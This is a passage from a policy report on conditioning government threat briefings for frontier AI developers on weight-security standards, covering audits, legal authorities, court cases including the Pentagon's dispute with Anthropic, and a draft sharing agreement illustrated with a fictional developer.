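These firms disagree about the cause. CyberSheath reported that assessors were taking bookings six to nine months ahead. Secureframe's *CMMC Ecosystem by the Numbers* attributes it to the contractors, most of which were not ready for an assessment. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* is more optimistic. It expected 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a year ahead of the department's forecast, and reported that assessment capacity was growing faster than demand. Those certificates would cover about 3 per cent of the companies that needed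 one.

The department had planned to start requiring outside certification widely on 10 November 2026, but it suspended that step on 13 July. Officials may now ask bidders only for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*, although the 110 requirements still apply and the government will assess some companies itself. A 3 September memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from their contracts.

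Small companies had complained most about the cost. The head of a five-person firm told a House subcommittee on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any repairs (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). By late October its reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the pause was still in force at the time of the hearing.

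Much of this trouble would not affect AI developers. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford a $200,000 audit, and a few skilled teams could assess all the frontier developers in a year. But the pause shows that a government can spend six years preparing outside verification and still drop it just before it becomes compulsory. Some contractors still value the certificate. In a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, most respondents were still working towards Level 2 or already had it (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*).

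Keeping the standard current would be a bigger problem for AI. The certification programme still uses a 2020 version of NIST's requirements, which NIST replaced in May 2024. Officials at the accreditation body told GAO that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year after the government finishes its new rules. A developer may replace its best model, and the systems around it, several times in that period.

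A three-year certificate has the same weakness. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, wants the programme to rely less on assessments of security at a single point in time, according to SC Media. The two-year authorisation that Mitch and colleagues outline for federal suppliers would reduce the problem by requiring a new assessment after any major change to the model.

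### Self-assessment, outside audit and government inspection

With the outside assessments suspended, most contractors are again assessing their own compliance, as they did before the critical findings of 2019. Two industry surveys reported by Kovacs (2026) in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* suggest that contractors have become more confident of their compliance but no better able to demonstrate it. The firms that ran the surveys sell security services, so they have a reason to find a problem.

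In November 2026, for example, two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that included inaccurate security assessments and missing security plans, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The alleged failures ran from January 2018 to October 2024, so if the allegations are true, the companies' own reports misled the government for years.

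None of this shows how often an outside assessor would overturn a company's own score. To find that out, the department would have to publish both scores for the same companies. A company can also get its own score wrong in good faith. Larkfield's head of security, for example, could report that no weights were on laptops, because nobody had told her about the copies.

An outside auditor is more likely to find those copies, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Accreditation is meant to maintain standards. Under the defence programme, an assessment firm must pass a government assessment of its own security, and a lead assessor needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing. An assessor could meet those requirements without understanding how someone might extract a model's weights. A firm that audited every frontier developer would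 also become a target, because it would hold a description of all their defences.

Government inspectors can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services work. But Mitch and colleagues warn that the government may lack people who understand AI systems, and that developers may treat official rules as a checklist and do the minimum. Inspectors are also scarce, as DCSA's backlog of reviews shows.

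| Method | Cost | Speed | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Mainly staff time | Fastest, and the company can repeat it after every change | Problems that staff do not know about or would prefer not to report |
| Outside audit | The Defense Department's 2021 estimates ran up to $117,768; a frontier developer would probably pay far more | Slower, with waits of six to nine months reported for defence contractors | Systems outside the agreed boundary, and changes made after the audit |
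| Government inspection | Mostly public money, plus the company's staff time | Depends on how many inspectors the agency has | Weaknesses peculiar to AI, if the inspectors lack experience of it |

An agency could combine monthly reports of changes from the developer, a yearly audit by an outside firm, and attempts by government testers to break in. The NSA already does something similar for defence contractors for free. According to GAO, in August 2025 more than 1,300 contractors were using its service for finding weaknesses in systems connected to the internet, and more than 500 had automated attacks run against their internal networks. Brackwell could sign up for both, but Larkfield has no defence contracts and would need a new arrangement.

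### What a simulated theft can prove

An auditor can confirm that a developer has installed a security measure, but this does not establish that the measure would stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND's experts disagreed about which measures would. Having testers try to steal the model weights addresses the question more directly. If they succeed, the defences have failed, but the agency learns much less from an unsuccessful attempt.

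Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is

(1 − p)^n

If an attacker had a 26 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, ten attempts in a row would still fail about one time in twenty. After ten failures, an agency that wanted the usual 95 per cent confidence therefore could not rule out a success rate of about a quarter. After three failures, it could not rule out a rate of 63 per cent.

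These figures also assume that the testers are as good as the real attackers. A private firm cannot bribe an engineer's relatives or spend two years getting an accomplice hired, and a government team would probably not have permission to. Such a test is therefore better at identifying weak security than at confirming strong security. An agency would still benefit from it, because it would quickly expose a problem like Larkfield's laptops.

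### What is known about developers in 2026

Evidence about developers' security comes from both the companies and outsiders, but it includes no published audit against RAND's security levels.

Anthropic has published the most detail, and reports that it has adopted one SL4 measure and part of another. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports some evidence that OpenAI is taking similar steps, but OpenAI has published less detail. OpenAI's safety policy promises extra security during development for any model that reaches its highest category of dangerous capability, whether or not the company releases it. Bearman criticizes the policy for leaving vague or unstated what the extra measures are and when they would apply, which would give an assessor nothing definite to check.

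Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same problem across the industry. They scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, so an outsider could not tell whether they had kept their word.

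These scores measure written commitments on many kinds of risk, of which theft is only one. A company with a thin policy might have excellent security, and the reverse is also possible. The low scores show that outsiders cannot verify much from published documents, which is a reason to send in an assessor.

The outside estimates of actual security, including Bearman's figure of SL3, are rough. He mentions Anthropic's lapses in 2026 and a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology. A company can lose private messages and still guard its weights well, so incidents like this one do not establish its security level.

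The external auditors due under the White House accord may provide more evidence, but they might not look at how a company defends itself against spies.

### Which level an agency could require now

SL5 would be an unreasonable requirement, since the leading developers appear to be about two levels short of it. SL4 is a fair target but a poor entry requirement, because developers have adopted only some of its measures and assessors would have to improvise tests for those that lack standards. Individual measures are easier to verify. For example, an assessor can check whether hardware limits the flow of data out of the weight store, and can try to run unapproved software on a server. An agency could require a few such measures by a fixed date and add others as it wrote tests for them.

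SL3 is therefore the highest level that an agency could reasonably demand in full today. If Bearman is right, the leading developers should pass or come close. Larkfield would have to centralise its weights, restrict who can use them and monitor their use, all of which other companies have done. A conditional status would let Larkfield finish the smaller repairs after it started receiving reports.

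SL3 is not meant to stop foreign states, so a developer could pass honestly and still be vulnerable to the foreign intelligence service described in a shared report. Passing would be good evidence that the developer could act on a warning. To keep the report from that service, the agency would still have to rely on holding it in a secure room and letting only cleared people read it.

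## What legal form could the condition take, and what limits it?

An agency could apply an SL3 condition without any new law and without telling developers. But a developer such as Larkfield would then never learn why it had received no threat information, so it would have no new reason to fix its laptops. To change what developers do, officials have to publish the condition and convince developers that the government will keep to it. They could put it in a statute, a presidential directive or agency rule, a framework agreement, or a contract.

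### Four legal forms

| Form | Authority | Whom it binds | How soon it could start | How the government enforces it | How easily it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress's power to legislate | Agencies, and any developers Congress chooses | Probably years | Fines, court orders or other penalties that Congress provides | Congress repeals it or lets it expire |
| Presidential directive or agency rule | The President's control over classified information; a rule usually needs a statute too | Agencies, and developers that want access | Days for a directive; often a year or more for a rule | Officials stop sharing | A new President can revoke a directive in a day; an agency normally needs a new rule to repeal an old one |
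| Framework agreement | An agency's existing power to share information | The agency and the developers that sign | Weeks or months | The agency suspends or ends the agreement | Either side leaves |
| Clause in a procurement contract, research agreement or other transaction | An agency's power to buy goods or support research | The supplier or research partner | With the next agreement | The agency withholds payment, ends the agreement or sues over false claims | The agreement expires or the agency ends it early |

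A statute could bind even developers that do not want the reports. It could also require agencies to brief every developer that met the security condition, and let a developer that lost access appeal to a court.

A President could act much faster, but a successor could undo it just as fast. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026, the White House issued Memorandum 11, which replaced a Biden policy on AI in national security. A developer that needs two years to reach SL4 might reasonably wait to see whether the next President keeps the condition.

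An agency rule would last longer but invite more legal challenges. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A rule that only set the terms of voluntary access would be legally safer than one that claimed a general power to regulate developers' security.

Section 4(c) of Memorandum 11 directs agencies to form partnerships with developers and leaves the terms to the agencies. They could therefore write a framework agreement now and include a company-wide condition without further instructions. They could take most of the handling terms from the Defense Department's agreement with its contractors.

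A procurement clause is easier to enforce, because the developer wants to be paid, but it does not cover Larkfield, which sells nothing to the government. A research agreement might cover it. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or expertise to a joint project, but no money. The Department of Homeland Security has used such agreements to exchange threat information with companies. Larkfield could join a project on protecting model weights and accept the security measures as part of the work. The Defense Department can also fund research and prototypes through an "other transaction", which avoids most procurement rules and might suit a developer that has never sold to the military.

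A framework agreement is probably the best place to start, because agencies could offer it soon and Larkfield could sign it. A presidential directive could then require every agency to use the same agreement.

### No right to classified information

Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. The Court wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". Deciding who can be trusted with secrets means predicting what people will do, and the Court thought officials with experience of the work should make that prediction.

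Larkfield would have an even weaker claim than Egan, because Egan had lost a job. If an agency declined to brief the company, a court would almost certainly not order the briefing.

But the Court also wrote that judges are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which leaves room for a statute. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), it considered the case of a CIA employee whom the agency had dismissed after he disclosed that he was gay. The Court allowed him to bring constitutional claims over his dismissal, but not to challenge it under ordinary administrative law.

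Officials can also limit their own discretion by adopting rules. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Court reinstated an Interior Department employee because the department had broken its own rules for security dismissals. The department could have dismissed him without giving a reason, but once it relied on security grounds, it had to follow its rules. A developer could make a similar argument if an agency published rules for ending access and then ignored them.

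A company-wide condition might also depend on facts that a judge can check, such as whether 200 researchers can copy the weights. A clearance decision like the one in Egan's case is a prediction about whether a person will betray a secret. A court might therefore examine a failed audit more closely than a denied clearance. The government would reply that the final decision to share is still a judgement about national security, and it would probably win on that point.

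### Conditions that go beyond security

The government may not withhold a discretionary benefit for just any reason. The Supreme Court explained in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) that officials may not deny someone a benefit because of his constitutionally protected speech, even if he has no right to the benefit.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups taking money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because they worked with prostitutes to prevent infection. The Court held that the government can choose which activities it pays for but cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

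A requirement to protect model weights would probably pass this test. It concerns conduct rather than opinions, and it is closely related to the purpose of warning developers about thieves. Congress could also impose the duty directly. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Court upheld a law that withheld federal funds from universities that excluded military recruiters, because Congress could have ordered the universities to allow them on campus.

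A condition requiring developers to support the administration's AI policy would almost certainly fail in court. A ban on criticising the agency might also fail, although an agency can forbid a cleared employee to reveal classified information she has read.

Publishing model weights is a harder case, because a condition that required a developer to keep all its weights secret would prevent it from releasing a model for anyone to download. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that weights deserve similar protection. An agency can avoid this problem by applying the condition only to weights the developer has chosen to keep secret.

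Officials can also break the law by making threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the allegations, if true, amounted to unconstitutional coercion. An official who told Larkfield that its briefings would resume once its chief executive stopped criticising the President would be doing something similar. Pressing a cloud company to drop Larkfield as a customer because of its chief executive's opinions would also be legally risky.

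These cases depend on why officials acted, and motives are hard to prove. Larkfield does have model weights on its laptops, so an official who disliked its chief executive could still cite a legitimate reason.

### Administrative procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions, but it does not apply to the President. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments. The Act exempts rules involving military functions, benefits or contracts, so an agency could probably issue a sharing condition without doing so. It might still ask for comments, since developers know which measures would interrupt their work.

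A court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. An agency that suspended Larkfield over its laptops while continuing to brief another developer with the same fault would need to explain why it treated the two differently.

The Act gives extra protection to anyone who holds a licence, which it defines to include an "approval" or "other form of permission". Before an agency withdraws a licence, it must usually give written notice and a chance to correct the problem. It can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public safety requires faster action. A developer could argue that approval to receive reports is such a licence. This argument is untested for threat-sharing, and the government could cite *Egan* in response.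 An agency would avoid most of the dispute if its agreement promised notice and time to correct problems.

### Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409

Under section 3(c) of the June 2026 order, nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new AI models. Opponents might argue that a sharing condition would amount to licensing.

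The wording gives them little support. A developer that failed the condition could still train and release any model it liked. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into section 3. It does not forbid licensing under another law or affect powers that agencies get from elsewhere. Section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal authority unchanged, which would include their authority to decide who sees classified information.

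A condition could come closer to licensing if officials combined it with the order's voluntary testing scheme. The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. An agency might be tempted to fill those gaps by briefing only developers that submit their models for testing before release. A developer that badly wanted the briefings might then feel obliged to get the government's opinion before every launch. The developer could still refuse, so the requirement would not strictly be mandatory, but such a requirement would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of section 3(c). An agency can avoid this problem by basing the condition only on how the developer protects its models.

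The phrase "as appropriate" in section 3(a) probably leaves officials free to consider a developer's security before sharing a classified assessment of its model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well.

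Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The Pentagon's DCSA had already given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the restrictions on Claude were in force at the time. At the February meeting, Hegseth did not call the models insecure. Passing a demanding security review did not protect the company when officials disagreed with it over something else.

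The courts disagreed about almost everything that followed. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the second decision.

| Question | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the statute cover? | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which did not describe Anthropic | Manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive |
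| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes, because they acted on Anthropic's public criticism | No, because they acted on its refusal to accept a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, and it could have corrected a basic mistake about its technology | No, because the government needed to act quickly |

The mistake was about whether Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. A senior Pentagon official warned in a memo that it could. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it has no access to a model after the Pentagon installs it, and the government did not dispute this. If an auditor had made a similar mistake about Larkfield's servers, a short meeting might have corrected it.

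The memo's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was also evidence of motive. But the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Pentagon's earlier conduct. Officials had tolerated Anthropic's public campaigning on AI safety for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits.

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under the second statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

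The majority's reading might also apply to poor security, though the court did not consider such a case. If the statute covers manipulation by "any person", officials could argue that a developer is a supply chain risk if hackers could easily alter its models. They could then exclude Brackwell from defence work over its security without writing any standard.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the Pentagon had skipped the statute's requirements on notice and response (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek 2026,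 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide who may receive classified information. Anthropic's strongest procedural argument in California was that it had lost the chance to compete for government work on the same terms as other companies. The law protects that chance, particularly when officials also damage a company's reputation. Companies have no similar right to be considered for intelligence briefings, so a developer that lost its briefings after a political quarrel would have a weaker case than Anthropic did.

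Judges may also hesitate to intervene before a case is decided. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the military's needs against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that had lost only its briefings would find it even harder to show that it needed urgent relief.

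### Threat intelligence as a political favour

Section 3(b) of Memorandum 11 tells national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. An agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year but must report each waiver in writing to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum lists "threat intelligence sharing" among the possible reasons for a waiver.

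The memorandum can be read as a threat, because a developer that quarrelled with the Pentagon might keep exchanging intelligence only under a waiver that officials renewed each year and reported to the White House. CFR sees the memorandum as a way for the government to gain influence over developers it cannot outbuild. Intelligence-sharing is one of the incentives, and contract termination is the penalty.

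The waiver lets an agency continue a relationship it would otherwise have to end. This suggests that the memorandum's drafters wanted threat intelligence to keep flowing even to and from companies they disliked. Breaking Defense noted that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model when the memorandum came out, and that the waiver allowed for this. The government also kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic while fighting the company in court.

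Section 3(b) covers only contracts. The memorandum does not settle whether a framework agreement that involves no payment counts as a contract. If it does not, an agency would not need a waiver to keep briefing a developer.

No public evidence shows that the government has withheld a threat warning from a developer for political reasons. Such a decision would probably be classified, though, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. Anthropic's experience does show that officials may use the powers they have over a developer in an unrelated dispute. A company-wide security condition would give them another such power, and a vague condition would be the easiest to abuse. If access depended on whether officials "trusted" a developer, they could end it after a hostile interview. They would find that harder to justify if access depended on a published list of security measures.

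### A draft agreement

The following agreement is an illustration. No agency has proposed it, and a real one would need more detail.

1. The agency sends unclassified warnings to every frontier developer that asks for them, whatever its security is like.
2. It gives classified briefings to employees who have clearances, have signed nondisclosure agreements and need to know the information. They read the reports in a government room.
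3. To keep receiving briefings after the first year, the company must pass an outside audit against a published list of SL3 measures. The audit covers every system that gives access to weights the company keeps secret, and the company repeats it each year.
4. If the company fails, the agency sends written notice of each fault. The company has 90 days to repair a serious fault and 180 days for a minor one. Briefings continue meanwhile, unless the fault endangers the shared information.
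5. If the company misses a deadline, the agency gives it 14 days' notice before suspending classified briefings. Unclassified warnings continue.
6. The company can appeal to three officials from agencies that took no part in the decision. They rule within 30 days and give written reasons, and briefings continue until then.
7. Officials may not consider the company's public statements, its political activity or its terms for government use of its models. They also may not suspend it because it reported a break-in.
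8. A senior manager signs each statement about the company's security. The agreement warns that false statements can lead to prosecution and, where government money is involved, to liability under the False Claims Act.
9. In an emergency, the agency can brief a suspended company about a direct threat. If someone without a clearance has to know, it follows section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526.
10. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice. Everyone who has read classified information must continue to protect it.

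The appeal panel is the weakest part of this draft because its members would all work for the President and could not be expected to resist an order from the White House. The agency could send each suspension and the panel's reasons to the congressional intelligence committees, which would at least let people outside the executive branch look for a pattern. A statute could go further by letting a judge review the audit.

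If an agency published the promise in the seventh clause as a regulation, a developer could argue that the agency had to follow its own rules, just as the Interior Department had to in *Vitarelli*. But in a private agreement that either side can end after 30 days, the promise protects a developer only until the agency ends the agreement.

### Larkfield fails an audit

Larkfield signs the agreement in February 2027, and its two cleared employees keep reading reports in the government building. In December its head of security signs a statement that all the company's model weights are on central servers. The auditor arrives in January and finds copies of the newest model on 14 laptops. He also finds two weeks missing from the visitor log.

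The agency sends written notice on 1 February 2028. Larkfield has until 1 May to deal with the laptops and another three months to fix the log. By 1 May it has removed the weights from 11 of the 14 laptops. The other three belong to researchers who say that moving their copies would delay a training run by a month, and the chief executive has sided with them. The agency gives Larkfield 14 days' notice of suspension.

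Larkfield's chief executive appeals the suspension. In March she told a Senate committee that the administration's AI policy was reckless, and she thinks that is the real reason the agency suspended the company. The panel asks how the agency has treated similar cases. Another developer, which had publicly praised the administration, also left weights on laptops, and the agency suspended it after the same 90 days. The panel upholds Larkfield's suspension. If the agency had given the other developer an extra six months, Larkfield would have had a good case and useful evidence for a court.

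The December statement was false, but that alone does not make it a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who makes a false statement to a federal agency about something important can go to prison for up to five years, but only if prosecutors show that she did so knowingly and wilfully. Larkfield's head of security asked every team whether it had copies of the weights, and three of them gave her the wrong answer. If she had seen a list of the 14 laptops before she signed, she could face prosecution.

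The False Claims Act probably does not apply to Larkfield, because it covers false claims for government money or property and a free briefing is unlikely to be either. Brackwell is more exposed because the Defense Department pays it. If it made the same false statement to get paid under a contract that required secure weights, it could owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The Act also covers reckless disregard for the truth, so the government would not have to prove a deliberate lie. A researcher who knew about the laptops could sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 per cent of what the suit recovered. Fear of such a suit might lead Brackwell's managers to check the laptops more carefully than an annual audit would.

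The repair period could weaken a case against Brackwell. Under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a court may conclude that a violation did not matter to the government if the government kept paying the company after learning of it. The agreement should therefore state that briefings and payments continue during repairs only because Brackwell has promised to finish them.

In July, while Larkfield is still suspended, the agency learns that a foreign service has paid a maintenance technician to attach a device to one of the company's servers the next morning. Two Larkfield employees still have clearances, so the agency can brief them under the agreement's emergency clause. But the building manager, who decides which technicians come in, has no clearance.

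Section 4.2(b) lets an agency head, or an official she chooses, tell the manager what he needs to know, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. An ordinary theft of trade secrets might not qualify. She would have a better argument if the agency believed the foreign service wanted to use Larkfield's model to attack American power stations. Whoever makes the disclosure must promptly report it to the agency that produced the information.

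Often it is simpler for a cleared employee to tell the manager, with the agency's permission and without giving a reason, to turn the technician away. The manager doesn't have to know that a foreign service is involved.

Larkfield moves the last three copies at the end of July. The auditor checks those laptops and the repaired log without repeating the whole audit, and the agency resumes the briefings in August.
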